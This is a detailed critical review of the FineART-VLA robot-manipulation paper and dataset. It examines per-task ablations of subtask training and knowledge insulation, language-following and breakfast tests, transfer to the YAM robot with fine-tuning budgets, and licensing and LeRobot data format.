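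The π0.5 result is reassuring for FineART-VLA, which starts from the same model. However, Cowling fine-tuned for only 6,000 steps on one task, while FineART-VLA was trained for 300,000 steps on 151 tasks, so two runs of its training could differ more.

*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) reports results from two seeds for each of its recipes for training with language labels. On a simulated household benchmark, policies that received the current subgoal averaged 13.0% progress with one seed and 15.6% with the other. Adding the overall goal to the prompt raised those figures by about 1 point, which is less than the difference between the seeds, so a single run of each recipe could have ranked either one higher.

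Fixed starting positions make the comparison fair but remove little of the randomness in the results. When Cowling tested the same trained model twice from the same ten positions, the number of successes differed by 2 on average. Across 12 such pairs of tests, 40 of 120 positions produced a different outcome the second time, compared with 44 expected if every rollout were an independent draw.

Choghari and colleagues don't say whether the people scoring the rollouts knew which model was running. Cowling knew while scoring, but later checked the scores against the recordings and found 27 of the 1,340 were wrong. Correcting them reduced the number of successes from 473 to 463. Errors of that size could easily account for a 2-point gap between models, but would not explain an 11-point one.

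### Results by task

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. Each cell gives the success rate, with the progress rate in brackets:

| Task | Both methods | Insulation only | Subtask training only | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cup on shelf | 72% (91%) | 96% (97%) | 64% (77%) | 72% (82%) |
| Fold towel | 32% (72%) | 16% (50%) | 44% (86%) | 4% (58.5%) |
| Flower in vase | 16% (75%) | 24% (74%) | 16% (66%) | 12% (41%) |
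| Tool in pegboard | 0% (55%) | 0% (72%) | 0% (49%) | 0% (65%) |
| Cup on saucer | 20% (73%) | 4% (33%) | 12% (69%) | 12% (58%) |
| Sort tools | 28% (69.5%) | 16% (76.5%) | 12% (58.5%) | 4% (50%) |

Subtask training helped most clearly in towel folding. Without insulation, the model with subtask training succeeded 11 times in 25, and the model without it succeeded once. If subtask training made no difference, a gap that large would occur in only about one in 500 comparisons. With insulation, the gap was smaller, with 8 successes for the model with subtask training and 4 for the model without it.

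It makes sense that labels would help with towel folding, which Choghari and colleagues call a more ambiguous task. The task involves the same kind of movement twice, and the instruction "fold the towel" doesn't indicate which fold comes next.

Labels appear to lower success on the shelf task. With insulation on, success was 96% without subtask training and 72% with it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time, and with this many task comparisons one such result is not surprising. But success was also lower with subtask training when insulation was off, at 64% compared with 72%.

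Choghari and colleagues call the shelf task "saturated", meaning that it has little room for improvement. That fits the model with insulation only, but the other three models in the table failed between 28% and 36% of the time.

No model ever put the tool in the pegboard, so this task lowers every average without changing the ranking by success. If it were excluded, the four overall success rates would be 33.6%, 31.2%, 29.6% and 20.8%.

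On the pegboard, the models without subtask training again had higher progress rates than those with it. With insulation, the rates were 72% and 55%, and without insulation they were 65% and 49%. The model that scored 72% missed only three stages before the insertion across all 25 rollouts. No rollout scored more than 75%, which limited how much the scores could vary, so the standard error of the average 16.5-point loss from subtask training can't be more than about 6 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference between these models.

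Several features of the training could cause such losses:

- The models without subtask labels had 43% more movement samples.
- A model that writes its own subtasks can write the wrong one, or keep an old one for too long because it plans on a timer.
- The wording of the pegboard and vase instructions differs from the training data, and Choghari and colleagues suggest that subtask training may make a model too sensitive to wording.

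Choghari and colleagues report a test in which a person supplies the correct subtasks, but only for the breakfast task. Running the same test on the shelf and pegboard tasks would help separate poor planning from the other explanations.

The saucer results favour the labels. With insulation, subtask training raised success from 4% to 20% and progress from 33% to 73%. The 40-point gain in progress is about three times the largest standard error it could have. But the model with only insulation scored unusually badly, 25 points below the model with neither method, so some of the gain may come from one poor training run.

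The tool-sorting results are harder to interpret. With insulation on, training with subtask labels raised the success rate from 16% to 28% but lowered the progress rate, the average share of stages completed, from 76.5% to 69.5%.

An outside comparison also found a small average effect. Wang and colleagues trained one policy to write its own subtasks and another to work without them, and tested both in simulation. Success was 90.23% with subtasks and 89.93% without. With changed lighting, backgrounds or instructions, the policy with subtasks did slightly worse. Success rates near 90% left little room for improvement, while rates on the six FineART tasks are much lower and leave more.

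### Training without the long tail

Choghari and colleagues also tested whether the harder contact work in FineART improves the model in general. They compared a model trained on all the data with one trained only on sorting and pick-and-place, both for 300,000 steps with subtask training and without insulation. Overall success was 24.7% for the model trained on all the data and 14.0% for the other.

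The fall is 2.9 times its standard error, so luck in the rollouts is unlikely to explain it. But most of it comes from one task:

| Task | Success, all data | Success, no long tail | Progress, all data | Progress, no long tail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cup on shelf | 64% | 68% | 77% | 88% |
| Fold towel | 44% | 0% | 86% | 29.5% |
| Flower in vase | 16% | 8% | 66% | 67% |
| Tool in pegboard | 0% | 0% | 49% | 58% |
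| Cup on saucer | 12% | 0% | 69% | 56% |
| Sort tools | 12% | 8% | 58.5% | 67% |
| **All six** | **24.7%** | **14.0%** | **67.6%** | **60.9%** |
| **All except the towel** | **20.8%** | **16.8%** | **63.9%** | **67.2%** |

The model without the long tail had 16 fewer successes, 11 of them in towel folding. Both the paper and the announcement count textiles as part of the long tail, so the team probably removed the towel-folding demonstrations. If so, the model was never trained on folding and would be expected to fail at it. On average, it completed 29.5% of the towel-folding task, a little more than two of the eight stages, which is about as far as grasping the first edge.

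On the other five tasks combined, the model without the long tail had five fewer successes in 125 rollouts, a drop of 4 percentage points, or about one standard error. Progress rose on four of the six tasks, and average progress on the five non-towel tasks rose by 3.3 points.

These figures do not support the paper's statement that every task except the shelf "degrades substantially". Success on the pegboard was already zero, and progress rose by 9 points. Sorting tools had one fewer success out of 25, but its progress rose by 8.5 points. The vase had two fewer successes and almost the same progress. Apart from the towel, only the saucer got worse on both measures, with three fewer successes and 13 points less progress.

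Choghari and colleagues also write that the remaining kinds of data nominally cover the other test tasks, and they conclude that long-tail diversity "drives generalization". If they removed the towel demonstrations, the remaining data didn't cover the task responsible for most of the drop. They don't list the 45 tasks they left out, so readers can't confirm this from the paper alone.

Removing the long tail also reduced both the variety of work and the number of usable frames, the latter by 29%, so the test can't separate their effects. The number of training steps stayed the same, so the model practised each remaining task more often. A fairer test would keep the towel-folding data in both versions, then remove the rest of the long tail from one and an equal amount of sorting and pick-and-place data from the other. If the first model did worse on the saucer, the vase and the tools, that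 would be evidence that practice with cables, tools and insertion carries over to other work.

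## Does the model follow spatial words and step-by-step guidance?

With subtask training, the model put a donut into the correct bin out of three in all 25 rollouts. It also finished a seven-step breakfast task in 76% of rollouts when a person gave it one step at a time. A comparison model without subtask training succeeded in 32% and 16% of rollouts on the same tasks. Neither model finished the breakfast task without this step-by-step guidance.

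Both tests used the original robot. Choghari and colleagues switched off knowledge insulation in both models so that the models differed only in subtask training. Neither test included the model with both knowledge insulation and subtask training, which had the highest average on the six-task test.

### Left, right or middle

The instruction was to put the donut into the left, right or middle bin, and only the position word identified the target. The comparison model succeeded in 8 of 25 trials and put the donut into the wrong bin in the other 17, so all its failures came from choosing the bin rather than from moving the donut.

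Picking a bin at random would succeed a third of the time, or in about 8 of 25 rollouts. Always picking the same bin would score about the same if the trials were split evenly among the three targets. Choghari and colleagues don't report which bins the model chose, but either way it behaved as if the spatial word were missing. It might still have used the word occasionally, because 25 rollouts are too few to rule that out. The 95% confidence interval for 8 successes in 25 rollouts is 17% to 52%, and a model that followed the word a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise would average 50%, which is within that interval.

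If the subtask-trained model wrote its own subtasks here, as it did in the six-task test, its perfect score means that it copied the right word from the instruction into the subtask and then moved accordingly in all 25 trials.

### Why a policy can ignore its instruction

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain how a policy can learn to ignore language. If every training picture of a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", the picture alone is enough to choose the movement, and training gives the policy no reason to use the words. They express this as a limit:

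$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \leq H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side measures how much information the instruction *ℓ* and the movement *a* share, given the picture *v*. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the picture. If three bins are equally likely targets, that uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the picture always determines the instruction, the uncertainty is zero, and the policy can't learn anything from the words that it couldn't learn from the picture.

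To test the idea, Lian and colleagues trained a model with the instructions hidden and ran it on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. In three of LIBERO's four groups, each scene has only one task, and the model succeeded in 86% to 99.6% of trials without instructions. In the fourth group, the same scene can have several possible tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. The model succeeded in 9.8% of those trials, compared with 97.4% for a model that received instructions.

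The donut test resembles that fourth group. The comparison model learned FineART's movements from whole-task instructions, and the dataset has only 151 tasks. If most scenes in the recordings fit only one task, the model could usually have ignored the text.

Subtask text is harder for the model to ignore. When a plate is on the tray and the bread and two donuts are still on the table, different operators may reach for different items, and only the subtask text specifies which one. The text matters most at the start of a step, because once the gripper is close to the donut, the image is again enough to identify the target.

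The starting model, π0.5, also has trouble with language. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that it did a task in 29 of 30 trials despite being told not to. Negation is unusually hard, though, so a model could fail that test and still follow words like "left" and "right". The same study found that such models do use the instruction when the scene leaves the goal open. The comparison model, however, scored no better than chance on the donut scene, which does leave the goal open.

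π0.5 may never have reliably connected "left" with a movement of these arms, or 300,000 steps of training on whole-task instructions may have weakened the connection. Without a test of the original π0.5, it's unclear which happened. Missing insulation may also have contributed, since Driess and colleagues found that a model without it had trouble following instructions. A model with insulation but no subtask training already exists, and testing it in 25 more rollouts would show whether insulation alone helps.

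### Do the whole-task instructions mention positions?

The model certainly learned spatial language from the subtask labels. If every subtask mentions an object, the 14.8% of object mentions that include a position word amount to at least 79,000 examples. Choghari and colleagues give no such figure for the 151 whole-task instructions. The dataset page lists these instructions separately from the timed subtask labels, so a user could search the instructions for "left", "right" and "middle".

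If the whole-task instructions lack those words, the test would compare a model that was trained on FineART to act on them with one that was not. That would still be a good argument for the labels, since they would have added something to the training that the whole-task instructions left out. But it would not support the paper's broader conclusion that subtask training lets the model "parse instructions, which a flat policy cannot". The 97.4% on LIBERO came from a flat policy whose training data included different instructions for the same scene.

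Besides adding labels, researchers can change the training objective. Lian and colleagues rewarded movements that reveal which instruction the robot received, and average success on another simulated benchmark rose from 55.2% to 66.5% with no new data.

### Making breakfast

The robot had to put a plate on a tray, then pick up a slice of bread, a pink donut and a blue donut and place each on the plate, in any order. The scoring counts seven steps.

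Choghari and colleagues call the task unseen because no FineART episode contains the full sequence. The dataset contains the separate steps, but the model has to combine them on its own.

They ran each model both alone, as in the six-task test, and with guidance from a person, who supplied each subtask in interactive mode and judged when it was complete.

| Model | Success alone | Progress alone | Success with guidance |
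|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With subtask training | 0% | 54.9% | 76% |
| Without subtask training | 0% | 54.3% | 16% |

The two progress rates are almost identical. With 25 rollouts of seven steps each, they correspond to 96 of 175 steps completed by the model that writes its own subtasks and 95 by the other.

With guidance, the models finished 19 (76%) and 4 (16%) of the breakfasts. If every step were equally difficult, these rates would require about 96% and 77% reliability per step. The per-step figures include retries, because the person could keep the same subtask in place until the robot completed it.

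Guidance also meant that the robot didn't have to work out the order of the steps, which was the unseen part of the task. A person supplied the order, and the robot carried out steps of a kind it had practised. The 76% is good evidence that the model can follow familiar commands in a new order, but little evidence about whether it can work out that order itself. The paper's abstract also refers to "unseen long-horizon tasks" in the plural, although the figure comes from this one task.

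### What does subtask training contribute?

Choghari and colleagues conclude that subtask training made one model do much better than the other, since both received the same guidance. This is a sound explanation of the gap between 76% and 16%, unless a training run was unlucky. It doesn't explain the rise from 0% to 76%, because the weights were the same in both cases and only the guidance changed. The 76% score therefore required both subtask training and a person's guidance.

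The comparison was also uneven. The comparison model was not trained on FineART's movements paired with commands such as "pick up the pink donut", and the 16% comes from running it in interactive mode, although only the flat mode suits it. π0.5's original training included subtask commands, so they were not entirely new to the model, but its most recent 300,000 training steps used a different kind of text.

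There are at least three ways in which subtask training could help:

- **Richer language.** The model learns each movement together with a specific description, so it can later follow similar descriptions.
- **The prediction loss.** Learning to write the next subtask makes the backbone represent the scene in a more useful way, even when a person supplies the text.
- **Better planning.** The model chooses better steps while the robot is working.

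Richer language seems the most likely explanation for both the guided breakfast result and the donut result, because both tests depend on connecting particular words with particular movements. But the subtask-trained model had both the richer text and the prediction loss, so the experiment can't rule out the prediction loss as an explanation. Planning can't explain the breakfast result, because a person did the planning. It is also unlikely to explain the donut result, since that task involves little more than picking up one object and putting it down.

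A new model trained to produce movements from subtask text, but not to write subtasks, could separate the effects of richer language and the prediction loss. It should train on the same 13.4 million movement samples, so that extra practice doesn't affect the result. In the donut test, the operator would give the model the instruction directly, since the instruction is already worded like a subtask. If the model scored close to 100% on the donut test and 76% on the guided breakfast test, richer language would be enough to explain the gains. Scores near 32% and 16% would suggest that the prediction loss is essential, and scores in between that both contribute.

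Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, ran a similar set of controls on other models. Their training text was more detailed than FineART's and included object locations and arm movements as well as subtasks. They compared several recipes on 90 simulated tasks:

| Training recipe | Text written during the trial? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write the text, then move | Yes | About 90% success |
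| The same, with the text left out of some examples | No | About 90% success |
| Learn to write the text first, then learn movement | No | 5.4 points above ordinary training |
| Learn both at once, in separate examples | No | Smaller gain |
| Receive the text during training but never learn to write it | No | Smaller gain |

Each part of the recipe helped somewhat on its own, and models that learned both to write the text and to use it for movement did best. Writing the text during the trial added little in simulation, but on a real robot the recipe that included this step performed best.

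These results make it plausible that the prediction loss also helps FineART-VLA. They are less useful for explaining the guided breakfast, because no model in Chen and colleagues' comparison received written steps from a person. Training with such text gives a model a more direct advantage when someone supplies it.

### Does it plan before it acts?

In the announcement, Choghari and colleagues describe FineART-VLA as "A Model That Plans Before It Acts". The model does write a subtask before it moves, but the breakfast test gives no evidence that its plans help it finish a long task. They also list "long-horizon execution" among the model's core capabilities and describe it as support for step-by-step guidance in natural language. That description fits the 76% result, but they don't mention that the model scored 0% without a person guiding it.

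Choghari and colleagues say neither model finished a rollout because one misstep is enough to stall it. Their progress figures suggest that this explanation is incomplete. If every step had the same chance of success and the first miss ended the rollout, a model would need a success rate of about 85% per step to average 3.8 steps, as both models did. It would then finish all seven steps in about 32% of rollouts, or 8 of 25, rather than none. Some steps must have failed much more often than others, or the robot must have missed one item and carried on with the rest. The paper doesn't break down progress by step, which would show which of these happened.

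The subtask-trained model's problem was probably planning. With the same weights, it completed the whole sequence 19 times when a person directed it, so it could usually carry out every step. When it worked alone, it may have written the wrong subtask, or written the right one at the wrong time because it plans on a timer.

To tell these two problems apart, the team could let the model write its own subtasks while a person decides when to ask for the next one. If success rose close to 76%, timing would be the main problem, and a separate program that detects completed steps might fix it. If success stayed near zero, the model would be choosing the wrong steps. The subtasks it wrote during the 25 failed rollouts would also help identify the problem, if the team saved them.

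After further fine-tuning on the second robot, a version trained with insulation completed the breakfast alone in 28% of rollouts, so the zero is not inherent to the design.

### Recovering from mistakes

In some rollouts on other tasks, the robot recovered from a mistake. Choghari and colleagues describe a robot that was carrying a tool towards the wrong bin and changed course. Another knocked over a cup, picked it up again and put it on the shelf. In the vase task, one arm held the vase steady while the other inserted the flower.

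These examples show that the policies can react to new camera images. Choghari and colleagues found the examples by looking through the rollouts and caution that they don't show how often this happens.

The examples also don't show that subtask training in particular helps the robot recover. Three of the paper's six examples come from models without it, including one in which the robot recovered from a mistake while sorting tools. The fallen cup and the steadied vase come from the model trained without the long tail. Only the change of course comes from the model with both subtask training and insulation. To measure recovery, the team could count every dropped object or wrong turn in the recorded rollouts and report how many of those rollouts still succeeded.

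## Does the training carry over to a different robot?

Choghari and colleagues briefly fine-tuned FineART-VLA on YAM, a two-armed robot with a different layout. It succeeded more often than the same starting model without FineART mid-training at every number of new demonstrations tested. With 25 demonstrations per task, it did as well as the other model did with 250. Models mid-trained on recordings of YAM arms did about as well as FineART-VLA on average, and one did clearly better with only 10 demonstrations per task.

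### A robot with its arms side by side

YAM stands for "Yet Another Manipulator". I2RT's *YAM Arm Series*, the manufacturer's product page, lists the standard six-jointed arm at $2,999. Allshire and colleagues put the cost of a complete two-armed station at $8,000, about a third of the price of the kit used for FineART.

Both robots have two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, so the model's 14 output values fit either robot, but the same values produce different movements. To bring both grippers to the middle of the table, FineART's arms reach towards each other from opposite sides, while YAM's arms both reach forward.

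The YAM stations that Allshire and colleagues built have the same three camera views that FineART-VLA uses, one from above the table and one from each wrist. The change of robot is therefore moderate, and the results give little evidence of how the model would perform on a robot with one arm, a different number of joints or a humanoid hand. Choghari and colleagues call the robot "Mobile YAM" in their conclusion, but they describe only tabletop tasks and never mention a moving base.

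### Which models did the team compare?

Choghari and colleagues started from the model with both subtask training and knowledge insulation, which had the highest average success on the original robot. They fine-tuned four copies of it for 5,000 steps each, using 10, 25, 50 and 250 episodes per task. They used the same six tasks as on the original robot, except tool sorting, and ran each fine-tuned model 25 times on each of the five.

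They did the same with three other models. One was π0.5 without any mid-training. The other two had 300,000 steps of mid-training on ABC-130K and on MolmoAct2's two-armed data, both of which contain YAM recordings.

The paper describes the fine-tuning as identical for all four models, but it doesn't specify whether the two rivals had subtask training or knowledge insulation during mid-training. They can't have had the full FineART recipe unless someone added subtask labels. Less than half of ABC-130K has these labels, and *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes pairing each demonstration with one instruction for the whole task, which an AI model then rewrote to add variety.

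So the comparison may reflect differences in training recipes as well as datasets. For example, if the other models lacked insulation, FineART-VLA had an advantage unrelated to its data. It's also unclear whether the YAM episodes had subtask labels, and whether the other models wrote subtasks during their rollouts or followed the whole-task instruction.

### Results on the five tasks

Each cell gives the success rate, with the progress rate in brackets:

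| Mid-training data | No fine-tuning | 10 episodes per task | 25 per task | 50 per task | 250 per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FineART | not tested | 14.4% (45.9%) | 26.4% (55.9%) | 27.2% (53.7%) | 33.6% (69.2%) |
| None | not tested | 2.4% (25.0%) | 6.4% (33.4%) | 8.0% (36.1%) | 18.4% (50.8%) |
| ABC-130K | 0% (22.5%) | 24.8% (63.0%) | 25.6% (66.0%) | 34.4% (73.1%) | 24.0% (64.7%) |
| MolmoAct2 | 0% (18.2%) | 20.8% (61.1%) | 19.2% (66.7%) | 22.4% (62.4%) | 24.8% (68.1%) |

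The model with FineART mid-training beat the one without it at every amount of data, by 12 points with 10 episodes per task, 20 with 25, 19.2 with 50 and 15.2 with 250. The gains are each at least 2.8 times their standard error, so chance variation in the rollouts is unlikely to explain them.

Without fine-tuning, the rival models never completed a task, which shows that training on recordings of the same arm is not enough for success. The ABC model's average progress of 22.5% is what it would score if it approached the object in every rollout and never grasped it, though other combinations of outcomes would give the same average. Allshire and colleagues recorded their data inside an enclosure with white walls on three sides, and the new test probably also used different tasks, objects and exact camera positions.

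Averaged over the four budgets, success was 27.2% for the ABC model, 25.4% for FineART-VLA, 21.8% for the MolmoAct2 model and 8.8% for the model without mid-training. FineART-VLA's success rate differs from those of the ABC and MolmoAct2 models by less than 1.5 standard errors. Those two models had higher average progress, at 66.7% and 64.6% compared with 56.2% for FineART-VLA, so they tended to get further into a task before failing.

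These results give YAM owners no clear reason to prefer FineART to ABC-130K. They matter more to owners of robots that have no large open dataset, because FineART produced a large gain even though it contains no YAM recordings.

The rows labelled ABC-130K and MolmoAct2 also aren't scores for the models that the datasets' creators released. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned their own MolmoAct2 model separately for eight tasks on fixed and mobile YAM robots, and it averaged 50.1% over 50 trials per task. Their tasks were different from the ones in these rows, and their fine-tuning stage was much longer.

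### Ten times less data?

The claim about saving data is based on two cells of the table. FineART-VLA succeeded in 33 of 125 rollouts with 25 episodes per task, while the model without mid-training succeeded in 23 of 125 with 250 episodes per task.

Choghari and colleagues write in the abstract that FineART-VLA "matches baseline performance" with a tenth of the data. The figures support that wording but don't establish that FineART-VLA does better. Its 8-point lead is about 1.5 standard errors, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 points in the other model's favour to 18.5 points in FineART-VLA's.

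The factor of ten also depends partly on which episode counts the team chose to test. If success rises smoothly with the logarithm of the number of episodes, FineART-VLA would reach 18.4% with about 14 episodes per task, a saving of about 18-fold. The same calculation for the progress rate gives about 16-fold. None of these figures is precise because there were so few rollouts, so the table supports only a saving of roughly ten times or more under these conditions.

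By the same reasoning, the other two datasets reduce the data needed even further. With 10 episodes per task, the ABC model reached 24.8% and the MolmoAct2 model reached 20.8%, so both matched the 250-episode result with a twenty-fifth of the data. That's unsurprising, since both had already trained on YAM arms. With the same 10 episodes per task, the ABC model led FineART-VLA by 10.4 points, or 2.1 standard errors. Choghari and colleagues reasonably attribute FineART-VLA's low score at this stage to the change of robot, because 50 episodes in total give it little chance to learn how the new arms move.

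The length of the fine-tuning stage is a more serious limit on the claim. Every model got 5,000 steps, whether it had 50 episodes or 1,250. The paper gives no batch size for this stage, but if it was 64, as in mid-training, the number of training samples drawn from each episode fell sharply as the data grew:

| Episodes per task | Total episodes | Samples per episode |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 50 | 6,400 |
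| 25 | 125 | 2,560 |
| 50 | 250 | 1,280 |
| 250 | 1,250 | 256 |

Other teams fine-tune for much longer. In their real-robot tests, Fang and colleagues used 50,000 steps with 16 samples per step, 2.5 times as many samples as 5,000 steps with 64 samples per step. Allshire and colleagues used 200,000 steps with 192 samples per step for their VLA, or 120 times as many. Both teams fine-tuned on one task at a time, so the difference per task was even larger.

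A model without mid-training has more to learn from the new episodes, so it would probably gain more from a longer run. Its success rate more than doubled between 50 and 250 episodes per task and showed no sign of levelling off. A user who had recorded 1,250 episodes would be unlikely to stop training after 5,000 steps. If longer training raised this model's 18.4% success rate, FineART-VLA would need more than 25 episodes per task to match it, so mid-training would save fewer episodes. Fine-tuning both models for 50,000 steps would test this.

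Allshire and colleagues found independent evidence that earlier training on many tasks helps. They fine-tuned policies for four delicate tasks, including taking credit cards out of a wallet and putting a cap on a pen. Policies first trained on 3,500 hours of varied recordings did better than policies trained from scratch, and 7,000 hours helped more. But all of those recordings came from YAM arms, so the experiment didn't test whether the training carries over to a different robot.

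The team already has a model trained with insulation but without subtask training. They could fine-tune that model on 25 YAM episodes per task to separate the value of FineART's labels from the value of its demonstrations.

### Do the other models stop improving?

Success rate rose with every increase in fine-tuning data for both FineART-VLA and the model without mid-training, which went from 2.4% to 6.4%, 8.0% and 18.4%. Choghari and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe FineART-VLA as "the only checkpoint whose success rate increases monotonically" as the data grows. The model without mid-training also improved its progress rate at every step, while FineART-VLA's fell from 55.9% to 53.7% between 25 and 50 episodes per task.

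The claim is true of the three mid-trained models, but it depends on differences of one or two successes. FineART-VLA's rise from 26.4% to 27.2% is one extra success. The MolmoAct2 model breaks the pattern only because it had 24 successes with 25 episodes per task, two fewer than with 10. Its results are closer to flat than declining, since it ended 4 percentage points above where it began.

Only the ABC model fell substantially, from 34.4% with 50 episodes per task to 24.0% with 250. That drop is 1.8 standard errors, and it's the largest fall among nine changes between neighbouring budgets in the table for the mid-trained models, so chance could account for it. If it is real, there are several possible explanations:

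- **Too few steps.** With 250 episodes per task, 5,000 steps may be too few to learn from all the variation in the recordings. But this limit applied equally to the two models that kept improving.
- **Conflicting demonstrations.** Allshire and colleagues observe that operators perform the same task in different ways, which makes the data harder to fit. A larger set of YAM episodes may have come from more operators.
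- **Lost knowledge.** Fine-tuning may have overwritten useful parts of what the model learned in mid-training. With only 50 episodes, the model can soon fit the data closely, after which the corrections to its weights become small. With 1,250, the corrections stay larger for longer.

Knowledge insulation might have protected FineART-VLA from the last of these, if the rivals lacked it. But Fang and colleagues turned insulation off when fine-tuning MolmoAct2 because they saw no consistent benefit at that stage.

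Overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples, is a less likely cause. In the YAM test, it should do the most harm when there are only 10 episodes per task, so it would make success rise with more data. Allshire and colleagues did see overfitting when they trained on 1,183 T-shirt episodes from one operator, and they stopped that run at 30,000 steps instead of 100,000.

The choice of checkpoint could also matter. Allshire et al. and Fang et al. both compared versions saved at different points in fine-tuning and kept the best one. A fixed stopping point can suit one model better than another. Testing the ABC model after 2,500, 5,000 and 20,000 steps would show whether its drop in performance depends on when training stopped.

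### Finding a cable among other objects

In a further test on YAM, the robot had to put a cable into a bin while a bread roll and a donut lay on the table as distractors. None of the three objects appeared in the YAM fine-tuning data. Choghari and colleagues ran FineART-VLA and the ABC model 25 times at each budget:

| Episodes per task in fine-tuning | FineART-VLA | ABC model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 36% | 52% |
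| 25 | 44% | 28% |
| 50 | 44% | 4% |
| 250 | 60% | 20% |

With 10 episodes per task, the ABC model leads FineART-VLA 13 successes to 9, which could easily be luck. With 250 episodes per task, FineART-VLA leads 15 to 5, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The ABC model's fall from 13 successes to 1 is also far too large to be due to chance in the rollouts. FineART-VLA's rise from 9 to 15 is less certain, at about 1.7 standard errors. It is more certain that the extra fine-tuning data hurt the ABC model on this task but did not hurt FineART-VLA.

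Choghari and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overwrote what the ABC model had learned. The results for the version fine-tuned on 50 episodes per task support this. It scored only 4% here but 34.4% on the five tasks it was fine-tuned on, the ABC model's best result there. It seems to have become better at those tasks and worse at everything else.

A policy can ignore its instruction when the picture alone identifies the task, as Lian and colleagues showed in simulation. With only five fine-tuning tasks, each with its own objects, the picture would usually have been enough. A model that ignored the instructions would do just as well on those five tasks but would have trouble with a cable it had never been asked to move. FineART-VLA may have resisted this because of its more specific labels, its insulation or both. The ABC model recovered a little at the largest budget, which a steady loss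 would not explain.

The scores can't show whether the robot picks the right object, although the team presents the test as a measure of that. Picking up the cable counts for half of the progress rate, and putting it in the bin counts for the other half. Across the four budgets, FineART-VLA failed 54 times, and in 50 of those rollouts it never picked up the cable. The ABC model failed 74 times, and in 73 of those it never picked up the cable. A robot that grabs the donut and a robot that reaches for the cable and misses both score zero. Counting how often the robot grabs the wrong object, or running the same test without distractors, would separate the two kinds of failure.

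### Breakfast and tool sorting on YAM

Choghari and colleagues then tested FineART-VLA on two tasks that were not in the YAM fine-tuning data. The model worked alone and wrote its own subtasks. It prepared the whole breakfast in 7 of 25 rollouts (28%), with 78.3% progress, and sorted both tools correctly in 3 of 25 (12%), with 60% progress.

The robot often completed part of the task even when a rollout failed. In the 18 unsuccessful breakfast rollouts, the robot completed an average of 4.9 of the seven steps. In the 22 unsuccessful sorting rollouts, it completed an average of 4.4 of the eight stages, which is slightly more than putting one tool in the correct bin.

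The paper calls this "zero-shot" transfer, which usually means doing something without any examples of it. Here it means that the model had no YAM demonstrations of these two tasks, though it did have YAM demonstrations of five others, so the robot was no longer new to it. In the results for those five tasks, "zero-shot" means no fine-tuning on YAM at all. FineART-VLA was not tested in that harder setting, where both rivals scored 0%.

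The tasks weren't entirely new either, since FineART contains similar steps. The five fine-tuning tasks also included picking up a tool for the pegboard and setting a cup on a saucer, which resemble parts of the new tasks, although Choghari and colleagues call the fine-tuning tasks "unrelated". The model had to combine an order of steps learned on one robot with movements learned on another.

There is some evidence that the training carried over. During the breakfast task, the model wrote a subtask for adjusting the tray and then straightened it. Annotators had labelled that behaviour in FineART, but nobody had performed it in the YAM demonstrations, so the idea of adjusting the tray must have come from earlier training. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

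The two robots can be compared directly on tool sorting. Before fine-tuning, the same mid-trained model sorted the tools in 28% of rollouts on the original robot, with 69.5% progress. On YAM, it succeeded in 12% of rollouts, with 60% progress. The 16-point drop in success is about 1.4 standard errors, so changing robots may have lowered the success rate a lot or very little.

No other model was tested on either task on YAM. The paper's rollout totals imply that only one version of FineART-VLA was tested, with 25 rollouts per task, but the paper doesn't specify how many episodes that version was fine-tuned on. Without results for π0.5 or the ABC model, it's impossible to tell how much of the 28% came from FineART. In the announcement, Choghari and colleagues write that the model "Generalizes to multi-stage tasks on new hardware". Its 10 successes in 50 rollouts show that it can, but it failed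 in the other 40.

The success rate was 28% on YAM, whereas on the original robot the model that wrote its own subtasks never finished the breakfast. Chance would produce a gap of 7 successes to 0 only about 1% of the time, but the change of robot may not be the only reason for it, because the models also differed. The model that scored 0% had no knowledge insulation, while the YAM model had insulation and 5,000 extra steps of fine-tuning.

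Insulation may have preserved the model's ability to choose sensible steps, or the extra fine-tuning may have made its basic movements more reliable. YAM's layout might also suit the task better, since both arms work from the same side of the tray. Choghari and colleagues did not test the insulated model on the breakfast task with the original robot. Another 25 rollouts there would show whether insulation alone could raise the score above zero.

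## How can others use the release, and what does Scale AI gain?

A laboratory that already has a two-armed robot can download FineART-VLA, record and label about 125 demonstrations, and fine-tune the model in roughly a day on one rented GPU. With that much data and training, the robot will probably fail most attempts. The release gives Scale AI a public demonstration of a service it sells.

### What can people download?

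The dataset's Creative Commons licence has few conditions. Anyone, including Scale AI's competitors, can improve the labels and keep them private, or sell a model trained on them. If they publish a modified version, such as one with corrected step boundaries, they have to credit the source and note the changes.

That licence doesn't cover the model's weights. FineART-VLA's backbone comes from Google's Gemma. Google released the early Gemma models under its own terms, which restrict some uses and also apply to derived models. A company planning a product should read both those terms and the licence on the model's page.

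The public videos have a quarter of the pixels of the originals. Choghari and colleagues trained FineART-VLA on even smaller images, so nobody needs the originals to reproduce it. But a model that accepts larger images could have used the lost detail. The release includes video from the low-angle camera, so other researchers can test whether that view helps with insertion.

The dataset contains about 6,900 hours of video across four cameras. At an assumed 0.5 to 1 megabit per second, the video would take up 1.5 to 3 terabytes. Users don't have to download it all, because the LeRobot software can stream a dataset during training, according to Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0*. The dataset page also links to a viewer that plays episodes in a web browser.

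### How does LeRobot match a frame to a step?

Until 2026, a LeRobot dataset had only one sentence of language per episode. Hugging Face then added two optional columns to the format. The first, `language_persistent`, holds text that applies until new text replaces it, such as the current subtask. The second, `language_events`, holds text that applies to a single frame, such as a user's interruption or a question about the picture.

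A subtask entry needs only a description and the time at which it becomes active. The invented breakfast episode would include these entries:

| Becomes active (s) | Subtask |
|---:|---|
| 10.2 | place the white plate on the tray |
| 19.0 | pick up the slice of bread |
| 26.4 | place the bread on the left side of the plate |
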